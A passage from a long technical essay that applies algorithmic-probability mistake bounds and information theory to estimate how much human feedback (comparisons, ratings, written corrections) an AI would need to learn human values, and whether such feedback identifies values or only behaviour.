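4. Pinsker's inequality states that d is at least 2(q − p)². For example, with p = 0.73 and q = 0.5, d is 0.110 and 2(q − p)² is 0.106.
5. Twice the expected total of (q − p)² is therefore at most K ln 2. Dividing by two gives the bound.

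Hutter's *Optimality* paper states the same theorem with a limit of K ln 2, which is twice as large because the paper adds the squared error for the second output to the squared error for the first.

### How many extra wrong guesses

Solomonoff's bound does not determine how often the learner guesses wrong. Suppose that on the nth pair, someone who knew p would err with probability about 1/n², and the learner with probability about 1/n. The squared differences between these probabilities would have a finite sum, as the bound requires, but the learner's total errors would grow without limit while the other guesser's would stay finite.

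Hutter rules this out. Let E be the expected number of errors of a guesser who knows p and always names the likelier answer, and let D stand for K ln 2. A learner that always names the answer it thinks likelier satisfies:

expected extra errors ≤ D + √(4ED + D²)

The proof starts from the pairs on which the learner and the informed guesser give different answers. On such a pair, the learner's q is on the wrong side of one half. If this raises its chance of error by x, then q is at least x/2 away from p, which adds to the total squared error. Solomonoff's bound limits that total, so x cannot be large on many pairs. The number of these pairs is also limited, because one of the two guessers is wrong on each of them.

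With a perfectly consistent rater, E is zero and the formula gives 2D, or about 1.39 K, slightly worse than the K from the halving argument. With a noisy rater, suppose K = 10⁷ and even an informed guesser gets 27% of the rater's answers wrong. Over a billion pairs, the informed guesser makes 270 million errors and the learner at most about 94 million more. Over a trillion pairs, the extra errors could reach 2.7 billion, or 0.27% of the pairs. The limit on extra errors grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so their share of all guesses shrinks towards zero. The formula can't be improved much in general, because for any learner Hutter constructs a case in which the learner makes at least half as many extra errors as the formula allows.

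### A rater who is right 73% of the time

An AI that learns from a noisy rater should learn to give the answer the rater would usually give, without copying the rater's mistakes. Suppose that on every pair the rater picks the output their values favour with probability 0.73. The learner disagrees with this answer only if it gives it a probability of 0.5 or less, which means its estimate is off by at least 0.23. Each disagreement adds at least 0.23², or 0.0529, to the total squared error. That total is at most 0.347 K in expectation, so the expected number of disagreements is at most 0.347 K / 0.0529, or about 6.6 K. Using relative entropy directly, without Pinsker's inequality, lowers this bound only to 6.3 K.

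The multiplier rises steeply as the rater becomes less reliable, from about 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time to 35 at 60% and nearly 3,500 at 51%. Hutter informally explains a similar pattern in games of chance. When noise is much stronger than the signal, the number of repetitions needed to send one bit reliably grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio.

The calculation assumes a reliability of 73% on every pair, which is a stronger assumption than 73% on average. A rater who is right 96% of the time on half the pairs and tosses a coin on the other half has the same average. The coin-toss pairs have no majority answer for the learner to match, and on pairs that are nearly coin tosses, the learner could disagree with the majority very many times.

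The figure of 6.6 K is also an average over the possible runs of answers, so an unlucky run could produce more disagreements. By a standard argument, the chance of exceeding 100 times this figure is below 1%, so we can be 99% confident that there will be at most 655 K disagreements.

### A version for independent examples

The results so far hold for any sequence of questions. If the questions are drawn independently from one fixed source, a related result from learning theory, often called the Occam bound, limits the number of examples the learner needs instead of the number of mistakes it makes. It applies to a learner that collects n answers from a rater who makes no errors and then adopts the shortest program that fits them all.

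Call a program bad if it would get more than a fraction ε of new questions wrong. A bad program fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all n with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most 2ᴷ programs of K bits or fewer, because their weights add up to at most one and each has a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ. The chance that any bad program among them fits everything is therefore below 2ᴷ × e^(−εn). The true program fits too, so the learner's choice is no longer than K bits. To keep the chance of adopting a bad program below δ, it is enough to have:

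n ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For K = 10⁷, an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99%, this comes to about 693 million examples. Halving the error rate doubles that number. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 921 examples.

The table applies each formula to four values of K. The second column names an estimate of about that size from the previous section.

| K in bits | Estimate of about this size | Mistakes, errorless rater | Total squared error, any random rater | Disagreements, 73% rater | Examples for 1% error, errorless rater |
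|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | Somewhat below fifty weighted goods | 10,000 | 3,500 | 66,000 | 694,000 |
| 10⁷ | Worden's cap for an animal brain | 10 million | 3.5 million | 66 million | 693 million |
| 8 × 10⁸ | Twenty manuals | 800 million | 277 million | 5.2 billion | 55 billion |
| 8 × 10¹² | Ten thousand textbooks | 8 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 52 trillion | 555 trillion |

Within a row, the largest and smallest entries differ by a factor of about 200. From the top row to the bottom row, every entry grows by a factor of 800 million. Uncertainty about K therefore matters far more than the choice of theorem.

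### Reading the numbers

Except for the Occam bound, these results limit the number of mistakes but not the number of questions the learner needs. In the toy case, someone could spend a year showing the learner only answers that are false, unkind and long. The learner would guess right every time without learning whether the rater cares about kindness. The number of questions needed depends on how much information each of the rater's judgments provides, which the next section covers.

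The number of rounds needed can be bounded when success means a good average over all rounds played. In Hutter's example, a dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with the colours reversed, and picks the die for each throw by a hidden rule. A player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up, so the player must be right more than three times in five to profit. Someone who knows the rule can be right two times in three. The universal learner is in profit after at most 229 K rounds, where K is the length of a program for the rule and the dice. The multiplier is large because two in three is only slightly better than three in five. The player must also bet on the likelier colour every time, because a player who bet on each colour in proportion to its probability would be wrong four times in nine and lose money even with full knowledge of the rule.

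The table's figures are upper bounds, and the real number of mistakes may be far lower. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, imagine a sequence that endlessly repeats one random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. Describing the image takes about 6.3 million bits, so the standard bound allows millions of errors, but any sensible learner will predict the image after seeing it a few times. The bound is loose because each observation provides millions of bits, while in the halving argument each mistake is only guaranteed to provide one. A paragraph of written advice from a rater might similarly provide as much information as many comparisons.

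Chernov and colleagues replace the standard bound with one for a learner that has already made some observations. The new bound on its future errors depends roughly on the description length of the rater given those observations, plus a term for the length of the record. That term is at most about 80 bits for a record a trillion bits long. The learner can therefore make few further errors even when K is enormous, provided that its observations already contain most of the information about the rater.

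Less informative feedback raises the limit on mistakes, which can then be nearer to 2ᴷ than to K. A learner told only that its answer is wrong can infer the right one if there are two options. If there are a million, it has ruled out only one, so finding a 20-bit answer could take about a million mistakes.

The bounds also give no information about when the mistakes will come. Imagine a rater who prefers the first output in every pair for a million pairs, and the second output ever after. A few dozen bits are enough to describe the switch, so K stays small. After a million pairs the learner will be almost certain that the next answer is "first", and it will be wrong. A small total number of mistakes therefore doesn't make a learner safe if one late mistake could be catastrophic. Chernov and colleagues note that one can say how accurate a learner is after n observations for simple kinds of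 data, but can't say anything useful about this for a learner that covers every computable process.

The bounds guarantee nothing about the learner's early predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program has more than m bits, nothing ensures that the learner makes fewer than m errors. If K is 800 million bits, the learner could get its first 800 million pairs wrong without exceeding the bound, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

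The bounds depend on the reference machine, as K does. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that for two fixed machines, the difference per symbol shrinks toward zero as a sequence grows. The values of a particular population are a fixed object and do not grow in this way, so the table is meaningful only for a plain machine chosen in advance.

For a learner that acts, the choice of machine can do lasting damage. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions. They construct a prior under which any departure from a given policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as the policy's expected rewards stay well above zero, so it never finds out that the belief is false. A learner that only predicts will correct itself, because it receives the rater's answer whatever it guessed, but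 an AI that decides which situations people judge may never receive the answer that would correct it.

### Realisability

Every result above assumes realisability, which means that the learner considers the hypothesis that generates the rater's answers. If that hypothesis is missing, its starting weight is zero and the limit on mistakes is infinite. For the universal prior, realisability means that some program computes the rater's answers or their probabilities. Hutter argues that this assumption is very weak, because all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision.

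The bounds can still apply when the true hypothesis is missing. If a similar hypothesis is present, and the relative entropy between the two over the whole sequence never exceeds c, the bounds hold for the similar hypothesis with c added to K ln 2. This condition is demanding because a small error that recurs on every pair adds up. For example, if a rater is reliable 70% of the time and the nearest available hypothesis puts the figure at 73%, the relative entropy is 0.0032 bits per pair. The total reaches 3.2 million bits after a billion pairs and keeps growing with each further pair.

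Another approach gives up the assumption altogether. In prediction with expert advice, which Littlestone, Warmuth, Vovk and others developed, the learner lowers the weight of a hypothesis that errs instead of discarding it. The guarantee compares the learner with the best candidate on the list and holds for any sequence of answers. One such bound, which Hutter quotes, is:

learner's loss ≤ L + 2.8 ln N + 4√(L ln N)

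Here N is the number of candidates and L is the loss of the best one, where a wrong yes-or-no answer counts as a loss of one. With 2 to the power of 10⁷ candidates, and a best candidate that errs on 1% of a billion pairs, the learner's loss is at most about 63 million, compared with 10 million for the best candidate. This guarantee is useful when some candidate models the rater well, but if none does, the learner may do as badly as the best of them.

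Realisability in this sense concerns the rater's answers, so a learner that meets it will come to predict those answers, including any systematic mistakes the rater makes. This does not establish whether the learner has learned the rater's values.

### Replacing the ideal learner with a real one

Nobody can run the universal learner, because its weights depend on K, which no program can compute. Sterkenburg argues, using a proof that goes back to Hilary Putnam, that no computable learner can come close enough to inherit its bounds. For any computable learner, there could be a rater who runs the learner's own program on each pair, sees which option it gives the higher probability, and picks the other. The learner would then be wrong every time, however many pairs it saw. The rater's program is only slightly longer than the learner's, so if the learner's program is a million bits long, K is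 barely above a million, and the universal learner would make little more than a million mistakes about the same rater.

The proof shows that no computable learner can have the K bound for every computable rater. Each real learner must favour some kinds of rater over others, and its guarantee covers only the kinds it favours. The proof does not show that real learners will do badly with people, because no human rater behaves like the contrarian.

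Some researchers treat the universal learner as a gold standard that real systems approach as their computing power grows. Sterkenburg objects that the universal learner's distinctive merit is its reliability on every computable source, which any approximation at a finite stage lacks. We also learn little from calling a system an approximation, because every computable method is an approximation under some choice of reference machine and time limit.

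A defender could reply that neural networks already prefer simple hypotheses, but this helps only if human values are short by the network's own measure of description length, and a universal theorem cannot settle whether they are. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who sampled a network's parameters at random and found that the functions it computed were mostly simple, as measured by a standard file-compression algorithm. This may help explain why networks generalise well. But every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every predictor prefers what is simple by its own measure.

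The halving argument still holds despite this critique. A learner with a finite list of programs, each with a time limit, can carry out the weighted vote exactly, and it makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the starting weight it gives to the true program. For a real learner, log₂(1/w) should replace K in the table. It may be much larger than K, and it is infinite if the true program is not on the list, so realisability, the assumption that the list contains the true program, becomes a substantial assumption about the particular learner.

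Even a finite list may be far too long to search. Özkural (2013), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, considers a universal search that shares computing time among all programs according to their weights. Finding a 400-bit hypothesis this way would take about 2⁴⁰⁰ times as long as running it, which is impossible in the observable universe. The smallest K in the table is 10,000 bits. Reusing earlier solutions cut the running time from 7,150 seconds to 245 in Özkural's own test on six simple problems, but the saving depends on how much the new solution has in common with the old ones.

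Practical learners often keep a single best hypothesis instead of taking a weighted vote among many. This saves computing time, but Chernov and colleagues observe that it can greatly weaken the guarantee, because a mistake may eliminate only one hypothesis, whereas a mistaken vote would eliminate half the weight. In the toy case with eight hypotheses, the maximum number of mistakes rises from three to seven. With 2ᴷ equally weighted hypotheses, it rises from K to 2ᴷ − 1.

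## Counting the bits in human feedback and comparing them with the need

The mistake bounds leave open where a learner's information about people comes from. Suppose human values are one of 2ᴷ equally likely programs, and a person answers n yes-or-no questions about them. There are only 2ⁿ possible sets of answers. The learner names one program for each set, so it can name at most 2ⁿ different programs, and its chance of naming the right one is at most 2ⁿ/2ᴷ. If n is 20 less than K, that chance is at most about one in a million. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give the example of Twenty Questions, where 20 good questions can pick out one thing from about a million.

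The argument does not depend on how the learner reasons or chooses its next question, so better reasoning cannot remove this limit. But some of the K bits may come from information the learner already has or can observe for itself, and people then only have to provide the rest.

### What one comparison carries

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. An unreliable rater provides less. If the rater picks the output their values favour with probability p, each comparison carries at most

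1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy of the rater's slips, the average number of bits needed to record whether each answer was a slip. For the rater in the previous section, who is right 73% of the time, H(p) is 0.73 × 0.454 + 0.27 × 1.889, or 0.841 bits. Each comparison therefore provides at most about 0.16 bits (1 − 0.841), so one bit takes at least 6.3 comparisons. The limit is 0.53 bits per comparison for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.03 bits at 60%, and 0.0003 bits at 51%.

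A rater who is right 73% of the time on average can provide more information than the formula gives for 73%, if their accuracy varies between pairs. For the earlier rater who is right 96% of the time on half the pairs and guesses at random on the rest, the ceiling averages 0.38 bits per answer, provided the learner can tell the two kinds of pair apart. The formula also assumes that the learner has no idea what the answer will be. If the learner is already 90% sure which output the rater's values favour, a 73% rater's answer is worth only about 0.06 bits.

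### How much comparison data exists

Developers collect comparisons mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's choices and then scores the AI's outputs. *UrbanAlign* (2026) lists the sizes of several earlier collections. ImageReward has 137,000 comparisons of computer-generated pictures, and HPSv2 has 798,000. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants, has 170,000 comparisons of conversations. At 0.16 bits per comparison, ImageReward contains about 2.7 kilobytes, HPSv2 about 16 and HH-RLHF about 3.4. A million comparisons would contain about 20 kilobytes, less than the file size of many photographs.

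Newer collections are not much bigger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has just over 40,000 human-annotated samples, which hold 0.8 kilobytes of information. *PosterReward* (2026) describes HPDv3, an image collection with 1.17 million comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) has 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to questions, or about 26 kilobytes.

The votes on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models, are far more numerous. In June 2026 Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes, which would carry up to 13 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes. This count should be treated with some caution because earlier figures were much lower. Contrary Research put the total at 3.5 million head-to-head votes in September 2025, and in February 2026 Arena mentioned more than 5 million votes behind a new product. Either voting grew very fast or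 the figures count different things. Five million votes would carry at most about 100 kilobytes.

Arena also had more than 10 million users a month, so 82 million votes is about eight per user, or 1.3 bits about each user. A learner may be able to infer something from these votes about the values most people share, but almost nothing about any one person's values. Many of the votes are also about whether code works or an answer is correct, which gives the learner little information about values.

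Private collections may be larger. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on this data, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. But the unpublished data would have to include five billion comparisons from a 73% rater to match the 800 million bits of the twenty manuals, the estimate for care at a zookeeper's standard.

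Collecting comparisons is also slow. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents, keeping only those where the user spent one to ten minutes trying out the sites. Even at one minute each, the comparisons would have taken 114 hours of human attention, and at 0.16 bits each they yielded 136 bytes.

### Raters who do not look closely

The figure of 0.16 bits assumes that the rater notices what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater with limited attention. The log odds that the rater picks the second output (the natural logarithm of the chance of picking it over the chance of not picking it) are

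η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better the second output is by the standard the rater would apply after full consideration, β measures how much attention the difference gets, and η covers habits such as favouring the longer output. When raters split evenly between two outputs, the outputs may be about equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that few people notice, such as a fluent output with a subtle falsehood in it. In the second case β is close to zero, and the raters' choices look like coin tosses. Each choice takes a full bit to store but contains almost no information about which output is better.

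Xing calculates how many comparisons it takes to find out which of two outputs is better. If the true difference is δ and the chance of a wrong conclusion must be at most α, the number is at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

Halving the attention therefore quadruples the bound. For a rater who is right 73% of the time, βδ is about 1, and a 1% chance of error requires at least four comparisons. If attention drops to a tenth of that level, the rater is right 52.5% of the time and the minimum rises to 385. Each answer then carries less than 0.002 bits, so a million answers carry about 225 bytes of information.

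Xing also proves a version of the counting argument that covers noisy raters. With M equally likely hypotheses, any learner names the wrong one with probability at least

1 − (D + log 2) / log M

D is the sum, over all comparisons, of the largest relative entropy between the answers that any two hypotheses predict. For a 73% rater, each comparison adds at most 0.66 bits to D. After a million comparisons, the learner therefore has at least a 93% chance of naming the wrong hypothesis out of 2 to the power of 10⁷, even if it chose each question based on earlier answers. The real chance is much closer to 100%, because each answer carries at most 0.16 bits, not the 0.66 that the theorem allows for.

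Uneven attention from raters can do more harm than scarce attention. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious only beside B. The majority is right about each pair. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each output a single score and makes the log odds of a preference depend on the difference between scores. Fitted to these preferences, it ranks B above A.

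Xing looked for this kind of distortion in 15,001 votes between 32 models on Arena. Circular patterns, which no set of single scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. After allowing for noise, using single scores loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, which is under 1% of the 0.16 bits that a 73% rater provides. Xing cautions that mixing different users and prompts could produce the same patterns even if no rater's attention lapsed.

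### Ratings, and what comparisons leave out

A rating on a five-point scale can carry log₂ 5 bits, or 2.3, and one on an eight-point scale can carry 3. In practice, much of this is noise. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) points out that rating paintings from one to five requires keeping an absolute scale in mind, while comparing two only requires judging which is better. Experts in that study first looked through a set of reference paintings to get the scale in mind. If a rater gives the intended grade half the time and otherwise gives one of the other four at random, a rating carries 0.32 bits. This is twice what a comparison from the 73% rater carries, and a million such ratings would hold 40 kilobytes.

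Developers often discard part of what raters provide. Lambert describes interfaces that ask how much better one answer is than the other, on a scale of up to eight points. Developers then commonly train the reward model only on which answer won, which reduces a judgement of up to three bits to at most one. Counting pairs can also overstate how much information raters provide. A person who ranks four outputs produces six comparisons, but there are only 24 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most 4.6 bits rather than six.

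The strength of a preference matters more than these few bits suggest. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how good a model could become with unlimited, error-free comparisons. They assume that a pretrained model already has a stock of strategies for answering, and that further training only decides which one it uses for each question. They also assume that the model can't distinguish questions finely enough to use the best strategy for every one.

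For example, one strategy might score 1 on two questions and 0 on a third, while a compromise strategy scores 0.9 on all three. The compromise is better overall, with 2.7 points against 2, but it loses two of the three comparisons. No number of further comparisons on these questions would show that it lost narrowly and won by a large margin.

Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best available model by a factor that grows at least as fast as √S, where S is the number of strategies. With 10,000 strategies, √S is 100, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. This is a worst-case result, and the shortfall may be much smaller for ordinary objectives.

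They do give a realistic example of a strategy that does badly in comparisons. When a model reasons through a problem, going back to check earlier steps is often unnecessary but sometimes prevents a mistake. For each of 50 questions, they had a language model, standing in for a human rater, choose between two correct answers, only one of which included such checks. It usually preferred the answer without them.

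In their theory, the remedy takes few numerical ratings. A number proportional to the square of log S is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. Noise can also help, because if raters err more often on close pairs, their error rate shows how close a pair is. But the learner has to know the exact relation between closeness and error, and Zhao and colleagues show that the guarantee fails again under another plausible relation. Feedback can therefore contain arbitrarily many bits and still lack the information the learner needs.

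### Corrections, demonstrations and written text

Written feedback carries much more information than comparisons do. Zheng and Meister estimate that English text carries only about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from what came before. At five characters per word, a 20-word correction carries about 100 bits, as much as 630 comparisons by the 73% rater. A demonstration, in which a person writes a good 300-word answer, carries about 1,500 bits. A book of 100,000 words holds 500,000 bits, three times as many as a million such comparisons.

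A person can give a useful correction without writing anything. Marking the one bad word in a 500-word answer picks one of 500 options, which provides about 9 bits. Lambert mentions research on feedback this detailed and on written comments, and notes that both complicate data collection.

These figures count everything in the text, and only some of it concerns values. A demonstration of how to reply to a complaint contains facts about the product and many arbitrary choices of wording. The writer's view of how to treat an angry customer may account for a small part of the information. If one bit in a hundred concerns values, the book still carries 5,000 useful bits, equal to the information in more than 31,000 comparisons. Nobody has measured the real proportion.

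### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister surveyed human tasks and found a rate of roughly 10 bits a second, which is also a ceiling on all feedback of this kind. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries about one bit. Someone who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded has to memorise one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a recent record holder memorised it in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A champion of the video game StarCraft also acts at about 10 bits a second.

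Zheng and Meister's table lists faster rates for some activities, with 39 bits a second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. The speech figure depends on whether one counts sounds or words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech but 13 for the choice of words, which is what matters for feedback. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* adds that existing estimates come from fixed tasks and natural outputs such as hands and voices. They do not establish a limit for every possible device, although Zheng and Meister predict that even a brain implant would transmit at about 10 bits a second.

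One person can provide at most about 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes, in a working year of 2,000 hours (7.2 million seconds). Actual feedback contains far less. A rater who makes one comparison a minute for the whole year provides 19,000 bits, or 2.4 kilobytes. An author who writes 1,000 words on each of 250 days produces 1.25 million bits, or about 156 kilobytes.

At 10 bits a second, people could not report everything they have taken in, even if they had access to it. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information at about that speed, day and night for a century, would take in under 4 gigabytes. In 45 working years, the same person could report about 0.4 gigabytes, roughly a tenth of that amount.

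### Choosing the questions

A learner that chooses its questions well gets more information from each answer. The expected information in an answer is the entropy of the learner's prediction minus the entropy of the rater's errors. The best questions are therefore those where the learner is unsure and the rater is reliable.

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) used a simulation to compare ways of choosing which pairs of items to show a rater. They gave 100 items hidden scores, simulated a noisy rater, and measured how closely each method's estimated scores matched the hidden ones. The best method when comparisons are limited pairs the items whose outcome is hardest to predict, an idea borrowed from Swiss chess tournaments, which pair players with similar results. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The usual approach,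 random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. A complete ranking of 100 items contains about 525 bits, so no way of choosing pairs could guarantee one from fewer than 525 yes-or-no comparisons.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, tried a similar idea on a small language model. Their system estimates the reward model's uncertainty, then compares the answer rated best with either another strong answer or the one whose chance of winning is least certain. With 1,400 comparisons, its best setting predicted 59.7% of unseen preferences correctly, against 56.1% for ordinary training, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, it predicted 63.5% correctly, against 54.9%, from one run each. Another AI model supplied the preferences, so the test shows faster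 learning of that model's choices, and human raters may be harder to learn from.

Careful selection of comparisons can fail when raters pay little attention. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos select pairs by how close the predicted outcome is to even, which accounts for the learner's uncertainty but not the rater's. A pair whose difference nobody notices stays close to even however often people judge it, so this rule could keep selecting pairs that provide no information. Xing argues more generally that better selection of questions cannot make up for raters' inattention.

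Even perfect selection of pairs cannot raise the maximum information per comparison. The dataset sizes above already assume that every comparison provides the full 0.16 bits, which random pairs rarely do. A sevenfold saving like the one in the simulation brings the number of comparisons needed in practice closer to those sizes, but cannot bring it below them.

### Labels from AI systems

Because human judgements are expensive, developers often have a language model make the comparisons. This produces many more labels but no new information about people. Let D be everything the model learned from. A program given D can retrain the model and reproduce its labels. Given D, the labels can therefore shorten a description of human values by at most the length of that program, which does not grow with the number of labels.

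Another AI that has not learned from D can still gain a great deal from the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes two collections that used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as the annotator. The labels improved on low-quality human annotation, but GPT-4 chose the better answer only 86% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, which limits the quality of the data. Asking several people also averages out some of their mistakes, whereas a single model tends to repeat whatever it has wrong about people, even over a million labels.

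AI labels can also make information easier to use, even for the AI that produced them. In an extreme case, described in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with rewards decided by coin toss. They prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Yet at one stage in OLMo-2's development, average accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points from 13.5%, with four of eight runs ending between 59% and 77.5%. They attribute the rise to skills the model had already acquired, which some of the random rewards happened to reinforce. The effect was erratic, and at other points in the same phase of training average accuracy fell by as much as 11.8 points.

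Arithmetic is a favourable case for practice, because the question determines the answer and the model only has to work it out. If a model has never encountered evidence of how a particular person feels about being lied to for their own good, practice won't supply it. Practice may help when the model has read the evidence but fails to apply it.

People can still add information by checking AI labels, though most checks add little. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a perfectly reliable verdict on one of its labels carries 0.29 bits on average, and most of that comes from the rare corrections.

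### Supply against need

The table compares several sources of feedback with four estimates of K. "7× over" means the source provides seven times as many bits as the estimate requires, and "49× short" means it provides 1/49 of the bits required. Each comparison counts as 0.16 bits, each rating as 0.32 bits, and each character of text as one bit. The last two rows use the ceiling of 10 bits a second.

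| Source of feedback | Bits | Fifty weighted goods (28,000 bits) | Worden's cap for an animal brain (10⁷ bits) | Twenty manuals (8 × 10⁸ bits) | Ten thousand textbooks (8 × 10¹² bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons (*HelpSteer3-Preference*) | 6,300 | 4× short | 1,600× short | 130,000× short | 1.3 billion× short |
| 1.3 million comparisons (Jahan and colleagues) | 206,000 | 7× over | 49× short | 3,900× short | 39 million× short |
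| One million five-point ratings | 320,000 | 11× over | 31× short | 2,500× short | 25 million× short |
| 82 million votes (Arena) | 13 million | 460× over | 1.3× over | 62× short | 620,000× short |
| One million corrections of 20 words | 100 million | 3,600× over | 10× over | 8× short | 80,000× short |
| 100,000 demonstrations of 300 words | 150 million | 5,400× over | 15× over | 5× short | 53,000× short |
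| 1,000 authors writing for a year | 1.25 billion | 45,000× over | 125× over | 1.6× over | 6,400× short |
| One person's working year, at most | 72 million | 2,600× over | 7× over | 11× short | 110,000× short |
| A million people's working year, at most | 72 trillion | 2.6 billion× over | 7 million× over | 90,000× over | 9× over |

Comparisons alone provide enough bits only for the smaller estimates, and their surplus for fifty weighted goods assumes an AI that already understands concepts such as friendship. Text provides far more bits, and the thousand authors would cover even the twenty manuals if everything they wrote concerned values. If only one bit in a hundred did, they would provide 12.5 million useful bits, 1/64 of what the manuals require. The entries are also high estimates for every source, because they assume that no two people repeat each other and that the learner uses every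 bit.

The table leaves out what an AI already knows from its training text and what it could learn by observing people without asking them. Observation may be the largest source. Arena's users had held more than 700 million conversations by June 2026, or more than eight for every vote. If they typed an average of 20 words in each, those conversations contain 70 billion bits, about 5,400 times as many as the votes. Most users were typing to get something done, without thinking about teaching an AI their values.

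Response times and gaze direction can also reveal more than the choice itself, as Xing illustrates with data from a perceptual task. And people act all day, whether or not anyone has asked them a question. At 10 bits a second, the waking behaviour of eight billion people comes to about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ bits a day, nearly 600 times the largest K in the table. But no one records most of it, and much of it repeats what the same people did the day before.

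## Checking whether the feedback identifies values or only behaviour

Counting the bits in feedback does not establish whether they specify the rater's values or only the rater's behaviour. The universal learner learns to predict a rater's answers, including the mistakes. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) extends this result to an AI that acts.

Random mistakes do little lasting harm. An image classifier can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, because the correct label is still the most common. Systematic mistakes do not cancel out. The 73% rater in the earlier calculations was right more often than not on every pair, but if a fluent falsehood fools the rater four times in five, more data on those pairs only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*,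 a forum post, quotes Yudkowsky's claim that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A learner that favours short programs will learn such errors easily.

Standard training assumes that each pair of outputs has a stable probability of winning and treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). But people also answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from feedback data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority's verdict on whether an output was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Whether to remove those annotators depends on whether an inconsistent answer still expresses a value, which could not be determined from the answers alone.

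### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open, although watching the person for longer would add no information to the table.

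Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why the table is not enough. They call its contents the person's policy, π, which gives an action for every situation. A reward function R represents what the person wants by scoring each action in each situation from −1 to 1. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behaviour if

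p(R) = π

The equation has two unknowns, the planner and the reward function, and we observe only π. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π satisfies the equation whichever reward function is used.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the person's preferences unchanged. If the person is perfectly rational, watching them in more environments narrows down the reward further. This doesn't work if the person makes mistakes, because their policy π already specifies what they do in every situation. The remaining ambiguity can matter a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about an AI that knows nothing about the true reward. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at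 least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Economists have the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results from 1993 onward showing that, without further restrictions, choices do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and concern for the future. Someone who eats too much may love food, care little about next year, or believe that sugar is harmless. Knowing one of these can help identify the others. For example, a player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so their choices can reveal what they believe about their opponent.

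### A man who overeats

Suppose a man takes a third helping most evenings, feels ill, and says he wishes he had stopped at two. Most people would say that he values his health but gives too much weight to immediate pleasure. The table compares this reasonable pair of values and decision-making process with four other pairs that predict the same behaviour.

| Pair | What the man wants | How he plans | What an AI serving that reward would do |
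|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Good food, and good health even more | Gives too much weight to tonight | Help him stop at two |
| Perfectly rational, fitted reward | To do whatever he in fact does | Always gets what he wants | Keep him doing what he does now |
| Indifferent, flat reward | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing in particular |
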